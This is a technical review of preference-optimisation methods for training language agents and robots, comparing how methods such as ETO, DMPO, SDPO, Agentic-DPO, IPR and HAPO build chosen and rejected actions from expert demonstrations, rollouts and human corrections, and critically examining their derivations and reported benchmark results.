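Most code gives the same output each time it runs, so luck doesn't affect the result. In this setting, repeated rounds of training with trajectory-level DPO and a related loss function raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH, a harder set. Models produced both trajectories in each pair, and the final answers determined which was labelled as preferred.

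Xiong and colleagues warn that the loss is biased and does not lead to the best policy if a person or another model supplies the replies. They suggest training a second network to estimate the state values and correcting each margin for luck, but acknowledge that the method then starts to resemble reinforcement learning.

ETO discards ties, which can make luck especially harmful. Suppose the keyboard shortcut works only nine times out of ten because the browser occasionally ignores it, and every expert trajectory in the dataset succeeded. When the shortcut works, the model ties with the expert and the trainer discards the pair. When it fails, the model's trajectory becomes the rejected side. The training data then contain the shortcut only as a rejected action, although it nearly always works. Filtering the expert data for high rewards makes this worse because it removes the expert's unlucky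 attempts and keeps the model's. Several rollouts per task would show how often the shortcut works, but ETO makes only one per round.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by assuming that people prefer the trajectory with less *regret*, meaning its decisions lost less expected value compared with the best policy. Earlier methods assume that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. If two robots both fail to reach a goal, their total rewards may be equal, but an observer would probably prefer the one that moved towards it.

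Under the best policy, an action's negative regret is proportional to the logarithm of its probability. The preference therefore depends only on action probabilities, with no partition function to cancel. This also holds in random environments, because regret measures what an action could be expected to achieve. Someone judging by regret doesn't blame the model when the browser ignores a sensible shortcut. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state.

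CPL provably finds the best policy given unlimited preferences from judges who compare regret. The main experiments used six simulated robot tasks and satisfied the assumption about regret by design, because the labels were calculated from a model that had learned to solve every task, not collected from people. With few comparisons per segment and direct access to the robot's state, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When learning from images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as a method with a separate reward model and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

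Results with real human preferences were mixed. On a dataset from a simulated hopping robot, CPL scored 109.1 and the older method 88.6, but on one from a simulated walking robot, CPL scored 48.3 and the older method 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking-robot preferences did not follow regret, because one person had labelled the clips using rules fixed in advance.

CPL's guarantee does not cover ETO's labels when chance affects the outcome, because ETO compares final rewards. Without chance, both approaches rank complete trajectories from the same starting state the same way, since the trajectory with the higher total reward also has less regret.

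### How length enters the sum

Trajectory length affects training even when the theory permits different lengths. In the example with five human steps and fifteen model steps, ETO's loss adds up twenty log-ratios with equal weight, so every update pushes the probabilities of five actions up and fifteen down. If the model got stuck and clicked the same button ten times, making that click less likely can widen the margin through ten terms of the sum. Training can then reduce the loss without teaching the agent much about what the person did.

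*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss called DMPO that deals with both the partition functions and the difference in length. It replaces the penalty on changes to the policy with a penalty on changes to the *occupancy measure*, which describes how often the agent takes each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count less. The occupancy measure is one distribution over all states and actions, so it has a single constant Z instead of one for every state.

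The constant log Z still appears once per step. Shi and colleagues remove it by dividing each trajectory's discounted sum by the total of its discount factors, so that log Z appears exactly once in each of the two sums and cancels. The environment's unknown probabilities also cancel because they are the same for the trained policy and the reference.

The resulting loss looks like ETO's, except that each step has a weight. The occupancy of a late step depends on all the actions that led to it, so early actions count in many terms and late ones in few. With steps numbered from 0 and a trajectory of T steps, the weight of step t is

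φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

As γ approaches 1, the weights for a five-step trajectory approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. When γ is 0.5, they are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, so the last two actions hardly matter.

Although Shi and colleagues call this length normalisation, it does not always remove the effect of length. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of each human action by 0.1 and lowers that of each model action by the same amount.

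| Weighting | Person's 5 steps | Model's 15 steps | Margin | Share of margin from the model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (ETO) | 0.050 | −0.150 | 0.200 | 75% |
| DMPO, γ close to 1 | 0.030 | −0.080 | 0.110 | 73% |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.020 | 0.038 | 52% |

With γ close to 1, the imbalance is almost as large as before. A smaller γ corrects it, but only by giving the later steps little weight. This is reasonable if the rejected trajectories end in meaningless repetition, but it discards useful information if the decisive mistake comes late.

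The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Shi and colleagues used the same kinds of expert trajectory as ETO for the chosen examples. For the rejected ones, they first kept all the failed rollouts, including those with repeated actions and meaningless words. With Llama-2-7B, DMPO scored 66.6 on WebShop against 64.1 for DPO, and 58.4 against 57.6 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. DMPO did worse on familiar ALFWorld tasks, at 43.3 against 47.4. In a separate test on ScienceWorld with another model, DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's held up. Small values of γ worked best with the noisy rollouts, and larger values worked best after cleaning.

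Cleaning the data often raised scores more than changing the loss did. After Shi and colleagues removed the noisy rollouts, DMPO's score rose from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. With the clean data, ETO scored 69.8 on WebShop, almost the same as DMPO, and 68.5 on the same ScienceWorld tasks.

### Segments of equal length

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that DMPO divides by length without proof that this is valid, and that it applies the discount twice. Shi and colleagues had already called the DMPO loss an approximation. SDPO (segment-level DPO) instead cuts segments of equal length from the two trajectories, so log Z appears equally often on both sides and cancels without division.

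The derivation of SDPO also has a gap. Inserting the occupancy measure into its formula should give early turns more weight, as in DMPO, but the published loss weights all turns equally. Unequal lengths don't need a remedy in a predictable environment, where the state values cancel regardless of length. But Ma and colleagues worked on negotiations and other social conversations in which a second language model plays the other party. Its replies vary, so one conversation may score higher only because those replies were more cooperative.

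The practical case for segments is stronger. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed trajectory as wrong from the start. In the hair treatment example, the failed attempt started with a sensible search and opened a suitable product. Those steps cancel only if the chosen trajectory begins with exactly the same text. If its reasoning is worded differently, training lowers the probability of a correct search.

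SDPO uses no human trajectories in its pairs. GPT-4o finds the turn where a low-scoring conversation went wrong, and the agent replays the conversation from that turn five times. The best replay becomes the chosen side if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o selects the part of the replay responsible for the higher score, usually three turns long, and SDPO pairs this with a segment of the same length from the failed conversation. After SFT, a Llama-3.1-8B agent talking to a copy of itself scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goals. It scored 8.29 after ETO, 8.28 after DMPO and 8.56 after SDPO.

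Ma and colleagues also varied the lengths of the two segments.

| Rejected turns | Chosen turns | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

They take this as support for their argument about the partition function, but training collapsed only when the rejected segment was longer, which suggests that an excess of downward pushes was at least part of the cause. Pairing a short human trajectory with a long failed one creates the same imbalance. The imbalance does not always cause a collapse, since the score was 8.19 when they used everything after the mistake on both sides without matching the lengths.

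Ma and colleagues also used GPT-4-turbo as an outside expert to produce the chosen conversations. These conversations scored higher than the agent's own replays, but the agent trained on them reached only 8.11, compared with 8.42 when it trained on its own replays with the same conversation partner. GPT-4-turbo's turns were much less probable under the agent's policy than the rejected turns, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this gap explains the lower score. Human trajectories may cause the same problem.

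Gao and colleagues applied a similar idea to tasks with tools and simulated households. GPT-4o produced the expert trajectories and divided them into subtasks, such as finding an object. From the start of each subtask, the agent generated a rejected segment with as many steps as the expert's. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3, compared with 63.5 for ETO. The method also used whole-trajectory pairs, pairs that branched off at single steps, continued SFT and a schedule from easy to hard examples, so segments explain only part of the gain. In a separate comparison, removing the schedule reduced the average from 67.8 to 65.3. Of the three kinds of pair, removing the segments reduced performance most.

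## Pairing single actions taken in the same situation

With shorter trajectory segments, training penalises fewer good steps. The shortest segment is a single action, and each pair then consists of two actions taken in the same state. The star and the heart in the bookmark example formed such a pair.

### What a shared state provides

As in the original derivation, the two actions share a partition function, which cancels exactly. That derivation counted only the immediate reward, but it also works for long tasks if Q(s, a) replaces r(s, a). Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterwards, minus any later penalties for moving away from the reference. The best policy then satisfies

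β log[π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) cancels too, leaving a margin of Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻). In the earlier example, Q was 0.9 for clicking the star and 0.1 for clicking the heart, so the margin is 0.8. Q averages over everything the environment might do next, so this margin has no luck term, unlike the one for whole trajectories.

Pairing single actions also assigns blame to one decision. If the agent searched sensibly before it made a mistake, the search is part of the state, so its probability does not enter the loss.

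The drawback of pairing single actions is that the trainer has to know which action has the higher Q-value. A click halfway through a task has no score of its own, because only the finished trajectory is marked as a success or failure. The trainer can assume the expert's action is better, try both actions, or ask a judge.

The trainer also needs two actions from one state. The usual method is to replay the expert's history up to some step and let the model act there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, instead searches recorded attempts for two that reached the same page. It pairs an action that an automatic checker passed with one that the checker failed, such as setting a priority field to "Low" when the goal was "High". All the attempts came from the AI model Claude, so no person supplied the preferred actions. The guide matches pages by address, content and goal but not by history,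 so its definition of "same state" is looser than the one used here.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) loosens the requirement further. It takes a good and a bad rollout from the same model and matches their steps by similarity. The two partition functions then differ, but the loss omits the difference. The similarity score also tends to be higher for steps where both rollouts took the same action, so training can raise an action's probability in one state while lowering it in a similar one.

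### How Agentic-DPO builds its pairs

*Agentic-DPO*, from July 2026, trusts the expert. After SFT, it builds a pair at each expert step it draws for training:

1. The current student proposes four actions in the expert's state. The environment executes none of them.
2. The trainer discards proposals that the software cannot parse and those that make the same decision as the expert, such as calling the same tool with the same arguments. If nothing remains, the trainer skips the step.
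3. Of the remaining proposals, the one with the highest probability under the student becomes the rejected action. The expert's action is the chosen one.
4. Training minimises the DPO loss on the pair plus 0.5 times the SFT loss on the expert's action.

The method divides beta by the square root of the longer action's length in tokens to stop long actions from dominating. The base beta is 0.008, so a pair whose longer action has 64 tokens gets a beta of 0.001.

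The same decision can also be written in several ways. A call to find a customer by name and postcode might appear in either of two formats, and the tool might be called "find_user_id_by_name_zip" or "lookup_customer_by_name_zip". During training, the state and both actions use the same one of these four combinations, chosen at random. This makes it harder for the model to reduce the loss by learning a preference for one format. Some training histories also contain an inserted mistake and a recovery, which leave the correct next action unchanged.

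After each round of training, the improved student proposes new actions, so the rejected actions reflect its current mistakes. The main experiments use five rounds.

According to the paper's analysis, the SFT term and the comparison push the policy in the same direction at the start. The SFT term has a strength of 0.5 and the comparison has a strength of β/2, or 0.004, which makes the comparison 125 times weaker even before the length scaling. The size of the reported gains is therefore surprising.

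### Results on three benchmarks

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. StableToolBench tests tool calls. In τ-bench retail, the agent uses a shop's tools to help a simulated customer, and in Mind2Web it chooses actions on web pages. DFT is a reweighted form of SFT, and GRPO is an online reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same task.

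| Method | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.2 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 93.0 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO scores nearly twice as high as SFT and matches GRPO, since the 1.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. DFT, which uses no rejected actions, achieves more than half of Agentic-DPO's gain over SFT. On StableToolBench, varied formats alone account for most of the improvement.

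The comparison with ETO on τ-bench is less reliable than it looks. ETO's standard deviation is 11.8 points, and its 9-billion-parameter model scored lower than its 2-billion-parameter model, which reached 28.5. At least one of the three large runs probably failed. The paper attributes this to the high variance of training on whole trajectories. It also describes both the training trajectories and the test tasks as the released τ-bench retail data, but doesn't state whether they overlap. All the trained methods used the same data, so an overlap would inflate the scores more than distort the ranking.

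Only Mind2Web clearly uses human demonstrations, which crowdworkers recorded on real websites. A language model produced the tool-use trajectories in StableToolBench's training data, and the paper does not say who produced those for τ-bench. Mind2Web's recordings are static, so the score of 64.4 is the percentage of steps at which the agent repeated the person's choice. It does not measure how often the agent would finish a task.

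Each training step takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which has to generate new multi-turn rollouts.

### What each part of Agentic-DPO contributes

The paper removed the parts one at a time on StableToolBench, using two small models. "Altered" is a version of the benchmark with changes such as renamed tools, reordered arguments and distracting extra tools.

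| Version | Qwen3.5-2B | Altered | Gemma3-4B | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| No initial SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No SFT term during preference training | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| No varied action formats | 88.5 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 61.2 |
| No recovery histories | 89.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| Neither formats nor recovery histories | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
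| SFT with varied formats, no comparison | 83.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |

Without initial SFT, preference training left the model unable to produce any output that the software could parse. This result is stranger than the paper suggests, because the untrained Qwen model could already produce parseable outputs (it scored 45.2), and the loss presumably still included the SFT term.

Without the SFT term, the comparison also lowers scores in varied formats, leaving both Qwen and Gemma about 10 points below SFT alone. With the SFT term, the comparison adds 7.5 points for Qwen and 4.1 for Gemma. Longer training may explain part of this gain, because no version continues the SFT term through the later rounds without the comparison.

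Varied formats and recovery histories make little difference on the usual prompts but make the agent more robust to altered ones. It is unclear how much comparing paired actions itself adds to robustness, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. After SFT with varied formats, Qwen scores 81.1 on altered prompts in the main table but averages 61.3 in the breakdown by type of alteration, so the comparison adds either 4 points or 26. In the breakdown, the full method does almost as well on the seven types of alteration absent from training (86.9) as on the two that resemble training (89.6).

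Another test used a different tool-calling benchmark, BFCL-v3, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the ToolACE collection. On the harder "live" part, SFT lowered the score from 56.1 to 51.5, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2.

Sampling two to four proposals per state worked better than sampling one, and sampling more than four added little. Agentic-DPO trained on a quarter of the expert trajectories matched SFT with varied formats trained on all of them. The 9-billion-parameter model needed only one round of new proposals, whereas the 2-billion-parameter model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit.

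### Why single-action pairs failed in ETO

When Song and colleagues trained on single-action pairs, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. They suspected that the labels were at fault, since each was based on only one continuation. Suppose the agent takes a sound action but then finishes the task only 60 per cent of the time. If the expert succeeded, the sound action is labelled as rejected in the other 40 per cent of cases.

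However, noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because gentler settings brought the reward back to 62.8 with the same labelling. This suggests that the original settings moved the policy too far. A five-step trajectory yields up to five single-action pairs, so the same settings may also have led to many more updates.

The loss had no SFT term to limit the damage. Agentic-DPO scored 18 points lower on the Qwen model without that term, though it did not collapse. The agent probably also began to produce badly formatted actions. WebShop gives partial credit for an imperfect purchase, and the untrained model earned 17.9, so a reward of 8.3 suggests that the agent often failed to buy anything.

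Oversized updates, with no SFT term to preserve the format, most plausibly caused the collapse. Noisy labels would then explain why the gentler settings still did not beat SFT.

### Scoring steps with rollouts

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) dealt with the noise directly in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. (This is not the group that trained the mathematics agents.) Their method, IPR, scores an action by letting the SFT agent continue from it five times and averaging the final rewards. It scores the expert's action in the same way, so the agent's later mistakes count against both actions.

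A pair enters the training data only if the expert's action scores higher than the agent's by more than a set threshold and the agent's attempt ends with a lower reward than the expert's. On ALFWorld, where a task either succeeds or fails, the threshold is 0.5, so the expert's action needs at least three more successes than the agent's out of five continuations each. If both actions are equally good and the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time after either, the expert's action gets a lead this large by chance in about 5 per cent of cases. With a single continuation, the figure was 40 per cent.

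The labels are less reliable on WebShop. Xiong and colleagues compared them with a rule-based score for each page and found up to 82 per cent agreement. They measured this on pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.35, but the training threshold was only 0.01, so the training data included much closer pairs, which were probably harder to label correctly.

The paper calls these step-level pairs, but each side contains everything from the shared state to the end of the task. IPR adds a loss on whole trajectories and an SFT term. GPT-4 produced the expert trajectories, and the student was Llama-2-7B. The table shows average rewards, with ALFWorld's unseen tasks in the last column.

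| Version | WebShop | SQL queries | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without whole-trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| IPR without step-level pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without the SFT term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Removing the SFT term from IPR lowers performance the most, even with better labels. This supports the view that ETO's single-action version lacked something to keep the policy from drifting. The step-level pairs matter more than the whole-trajectory pairs, but IPR takes three times as long to train as ETO. A trained reward model can replace the rollouts, although this lowers the WebShop reward from 71.3 to 68.9.

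The advantage did not last with newer models. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, IPR averaged 63.8 and ETO 63.5 for the 7-billion-parameter student, and both averaged about 55.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

### Comparing groups of actions

Some actions make sense only together. To take an apple from a fridge, an agent has to go to the fridge, open it and pick up the apple. Five rollouts may not show the value of going to the fridge. Gao and colleagues' method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), therefore also compares groups of actions.

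Both groups start in the same state, so in a predictable environment the margin is any difference in reward along the way plus the difference in value between their end states. HPL estimates how promising each end state is by running five rollouts from it. It uses these estimates to filter the pairs and schedule training, starting with short groups and large differences in reward.

How the trajectories were cut into groups had only a moderate effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 65.2 with three equal groups per trajectory, 66.3 with groups of three steps, 66.9 with cuts where the model was most uncertain, and 67.3 when GPT-4o was asked to find meaningful subtasks. For the smaller model, GPT-4o's cuts again scored highest, at 59.4, followed by three equal groups at 58.5.

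Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that groups of the right length reduce noise while adding little bias. The right length depends on a discount factor, which they say is close to 1 in these tasks. With a discount of 0.99, a beta of 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives groups of 528 steps. The tasks usually take fewer than 20 steps, so the support for short groups comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

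### Weighting the steps that matter

Another approach keeps every step but gives most of them little weight. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to phone tasks where people disagree about the best way to proceed. Eight annotators spent about 320 hours recording 151 tasks in two roles. In one, they protected their privacy, for example by refusing permissions or logging out afterwards, and in the other they put convenience first.

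Both recordings in every pair come from people, and both complete the task. The type of user described in the prompt determines which one is chosen, so the same two recordings can appear in another pair with the chosen and rejected sides swapped. The preference therefore does not depend on who acted.

The method, TIPO, lines up the two trajectories and fills gaps in the shorter one with a "no action" placeholder. A language model helps find where the trajectories diverge, and a person checks the result. At each position, the method multiplies the margin by a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the difference in privacy scores, so neutral steps have little or no effect on training. A second factor sets the margin to zero wherever the chosen side is a placeholder.

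The states match exactly only until the trajectories diverge. After that, the two people may be looking at different screens, but the loss still treats each pair of steps as responses to the same situation. The second factor also has a drawback when a user wants convenience and the privacy-minded trajectory contains an extra logout. The chosen side at that position is a placeholder, so the model never learns from that pair to skip the logout.

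Lin and colleagues tested TIPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. "Compliance" measures how closely the agent reproduces the behaviour that each of two types of user wants, and "distinction" is the share of tasks in which the agent clearly behaves differently for the two types.

| Method | Step success | Compliance | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.2% | 36.9 | 59.3% |
| DPO | 65.3% | 31.9 | 59.3% |
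| TIPO without step weights | 65.3% | 35.5 | 59.3% |
| TIPO without the placeholder rule | 65.6% | 38.9 | 63.0% |
| TIPO | 65.6% | 46.2 | 66.7% |

Ordinary DPO lowered compliance, even though every action in its pairs came from a person. TIPO raised compliance by 9 points over SFT without reducing step success. The evidence on distinction is weaker, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of 27 tasks, which would put TIPO two tasks ahead of DPO.

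### When two actions are equally good

TIPO's users would disagree about which action is better. In other cases, neither action is better. For example, clicking the star and pressing the keyboard shortcut both add the bookmark, but Agentic-DPO treats them as different decisions, so the shortcut can become the rejected action.

At first this rarely happens. With the earlier probabilities of 0.2 for the star, 0.6 for the heart and 0.2 for the shortcut, the heart is the most likely alternative to the star and appears among four proposals 97 per cent of the time. The shortcut becomes the rejected action in only 2.4 per cent of cases.

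Suppose training has worked, and the probabilities are now 0.70 for the star, 0.05 for the heart and 0.25 for the shortcut. The shortcut is the most likely alternative to the star, and it becomes the rejected action 68 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the heart. In the other 24 per cent of cases, all four proposals are the star and the trainer skips the step. Refreshing the proposals therefore makes this error more common as the student improves. This may be one reason extra rounds stopped helping, although the paper did not test it.

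Rejecting the shortcut does no immediate harm, because the star still works, but it becomes a problem if the agent also avoids the shortcut on a page where the star is hidden. A large dataset might contain other people who used the shortcut in the same state, and their pairs would favour the shortcut. In long tasks, however, two people seldom reach exactly the same state. The paper's proof for its choice of rejected action also assumes that each state has only one correct expert action.

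Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume in *Agentic Critical Training* that sampled actions are worse than the expert's on average, and they remove only those that match the expert's exactly. Their experts were specialised agents or people, and the sampled actions came from a model with no training on the tasks, so the assumption is safer here than for a well-trained student. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model to pick the expert's action from each pair, then applied SFT. Adding the reinforcement learning stage raised the average over three benchmarks by 6.3 points for one model and 5.4 for another, so such pairs can be useful even when some labels are wrong.

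*PivotRL* (2026) suggests how much the errors can reduce performance. It samples actions in states from existing trajectories and trains with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. When it rewarded only exact copies of the demonstrated action, the model scored 57.3 on τ²-Bench, a test of conversational tool use, slightly below the 58.4 from SFT on the same data. Rewarding any action that a checker accepted, and training only on states where some samples succeeded and others failed, raised the score to 63.8. Because the two changes were made together, the gain can't be attributed to the checker alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the full method scored 32.7, below SFT's 37.4.

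In theory, rewarding every acceptable action avoids the bookmark problem. *PivotRL* proves that the best policy under such a reward raises the total probability of the acceptable actions and leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, as in the earlier calculation that gave the star and the shortcut equal rewards.

A simple way to avoid building a preference pair from two equivalent actions is to compare their effects instead of their wording. *Apprentice* (2026), which trains game-playing agents with scripted experts, counts two actions as the same if they have the same effect on the input devices. Two ways of pressing the same key would therefore count as the same action, but a mouse click and a keyboard shortcut would still count as different, even if they had the same result.

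Another option is to try both actions. In *Skill or Skip?* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues let a model continue from the same state with and without calling a stored procedure. If only one branch succeeds, they prefer it. If both succeed, they prefer the shorter one, and if both fail, they discard the pair. This replaces the arbitrary preference for the expert with a deliberate preference for efficiency, though a branch can still be preferred because of luck.

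Judging actions by a run's outcome can mislabel a good action even when the trainer uses only failed attempts. *VH-GPO* (2026) pairs a teacher model's action from a successful run with the student's action from a failed run, at the first point where they differ. If the student used the shortcut there and made its real mistake three steps later, the pair wrongly marks the shortcut as the worse action. A checker that judges each action separately, as in *What Broke & Why*, would accept both the shortcut and the star, so they would never be paired with each other. The quality of the pairs then depends on how reliably the checker identifies good actions that the expert did not take.

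## Collecting human corrections of an agent's mistakes

A trainer can ask people to find and correct the agent's mistakes instead of relying on an automatic checker. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) built pairs from such corrections for an agent of the same name, which operates computers using only screenshots.

### Two corrections for each mistake

The agent first attempts tasks on hundreds of virtual machines. Annotators find a step in the recorded attempts where the agent went wrong and write the thought and action it should have produced. They then write a thought and action for the next step, as if the mistake had already happened. This second thought has to acknowledge the mistake, and the action has to start repairing it.

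Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a bookmark. The agent means to bookmark a page but clicks the button that closes it.

| Pair | State | Rejected (agent) | Chosen (annotator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | The page is open | Click the close button | Click the bookmark button |
| Post-reflection | The agent has just closed the page | The agent's actual next action, such as clicking where the bookmark button used to be | Note the mistake and reopen the page |

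Both sides of each pair start from the same state, as DPO's derivation requires. The first pair discourages the mistake, and the second trains the agent to recover from a state that never appears in error-free demonstrations, which was also the purpose of DAgger.

SFT trains on the annotators' corrected steps and ignores the wrong ones. DPO then trains on pairs of corrected and wrong steps, with the SFT model as the reference. The success rates in the table are averages over three runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

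| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 18.8% | 22.7% |

The gains are about 4 tasks for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. Qin and colleagues attribute the gains to the rejected actions. The SFT model had already trained on the corrected steps, but DPO trained it on them further. No comparison model received extra SFT instead, so the results can't separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of more training. They also report DPO results only for OSWorld, which they chose because it benefited most from the DPO phase.

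### From takeovers to labels

People usually correct a robot's mistakes by taking over the controls. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such takeovers to train OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. An operator watched the robot and stepped in when it got into difficulty.

The HAPO method labels the robot's last ten actions before the operator takes over as undesirable. It labels the robot's other actions, the operator's actions and the original demonstrations as desirable.

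These labels don't form pairs. By the time the operator acts, the arm has moved and may have knocked something over, so the two actions belong to different states. HAPO therefore adapts KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a loss that needs only a desirable or undesirable label for each action. With r as the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, training maximises

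λ_D σ(r − z₀) for a desirable action

λ_U σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable action

z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which is the average value of r over the policy's own actions. The loss compares each action's r with z₀ instead of with the r of a paired action. Training pushes r above this average for desirable actions and below it for undesirable ones. The two λ values weight the desirable and undesirable actions.

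### When actions are continuous

Clicking the star is clearly different from clicking the heart, but moving a robot arm 20 millimetres is almost the same as moving it 21. OpenVLA divides each range of movement into intervals and outputs the interval's number as a token. The usual loss treats neighbouring and distant intervals as equally wrong, although a neighbouring movement might work as well as the target.

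HAPO corrects for this by measuring the distance between the policy's predicted movement and the recorded one. It divides each distance by the total for the batch to get a share w, then sets the weights to

λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D w) and λ_U = exp(−β_U w)

The constants β_D and β_U, which are separate from DPO's beta, control how quickly the weights change. If both are 5, a desirable action far from the policy's prediction, with a share of 0.3, gets a weight of 0.78, while a close one, with a share of 0.02, gets 0.10. Undesirable actions with the same shares get weights of 0.22 and 0.90. Training therefore concentrates on human actions that the policy doesn't yet reproduce and on failures that it would still repeat.

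Xia and colleagues collected 50 trajectories with interventions for each of four simulated tasks. The base policy succeeded in 40.5 per cent of attempts on average. Imitating the corrections gave 39.0 per cent, KTO 44.5 and HAPO 48.0. (The paper prints 43.5 for KTO, but KTO's scores on the four tasks average 44.5.) Most of the gain from the weights came from one task, making coffee, where success rose from 48 to 60 per cent. DPO scored 37.0 per cent, but its rejected actions were the base model's predictions with random noise added, so the result doesn't show how well DPO learns from real mistakes.

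On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick, training with HAPO on 20 trajectories with interventions raised successes from 13 to 17 out of 20, while imitation left them at 13. HAPO also reduced forgetting. After training on altered versions of three simulated tasks, success on the original versions rose from 39.3 to 45.3 per cent with HAPO but fell to 30.7 per cent with imitation.

### Recording what the robot would have done

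On a robot, the policy's action and the person's correction can share a state if the policy keeps making predictions while the person is in control. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PHIL. Every half second, the policy predicts the next 1.5 seconds of movement, but the robot doesn't execute these predictions during a takeover. PHIL pairs each prediction with the 1.5 seconds of movement that actually followed from the same state.

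The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's predicted path in the room, and can take over before the robot makes a mistake. Handing back control counts as accepting the latest prediction, so the trainer never uses that prediction as a rejected action. A three-second takeover covers six predictions, so it gives up to five preference pairs. If the operator hands back control early, the end of a chosen movement may come from the policy rather than the operator.

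One of the two policies in the experiments is a diffusion policy, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. The probability it assigns to a finished movement is hard to compute, so PHIL uses the imitation loss instead. The margin is β times the amount by which the loss on the rejected movement exceeds the loss on the chosen one. There is no reference policy, but training continues to imitate the original demonstrations. PHIL is therefore related to DPO but is a different method.

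Jiang and colleagues compared this loss with plain imitation, using operators' early corrections, late corrections made without the headset, and a mixture of the two. Each condition used five correction episodes per task. The table shows the diffusion policy's success rates averaged over four tasks, with 25 attempts per task.

| Corrections | Imitation | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 37% | 31% |
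| Early | 40% | 54% |
| Mixed | 52% | 12% |

The early corrections are the clearest evidence that rejected actions help. Both methods used the same human movements and demonstrations, so the 14-point difference comes from how the preference loss used the robot's predictions. Nearly all of that difference came from two tasks, folding a towel and cooking a carrot.

The mixed data show that this benefit is fragile. Imitation did better with the mixture than with either kind of correction alone, but the preference loss did far worse. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that late corrections often begin by backing away from an error, while early ones go straight towards the goal, so the two kinds of pair may favour opposite movements in similar states.

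### When people step in

The timing of a takeover does not show exactly when the mistake happened. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The estimated value of the robot's individual actions was about the same whether or not someone intervened. People instead intervened when the robot had made little progress or lost ground over the preceding steps.

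HAPO labels the ten steps before a person intervenes as undesirable, so it can miss earlier mistakes. Xia and colleagues' real robot ran at 20 actions per second, so ten steps cover half a second. If the robot made its mistake three seconds before the person intervened, HAPO labels the mistake as desirable and may label harmless later actions as undesirable. A longer window would catch more mistakes but also mislabel more good actions.

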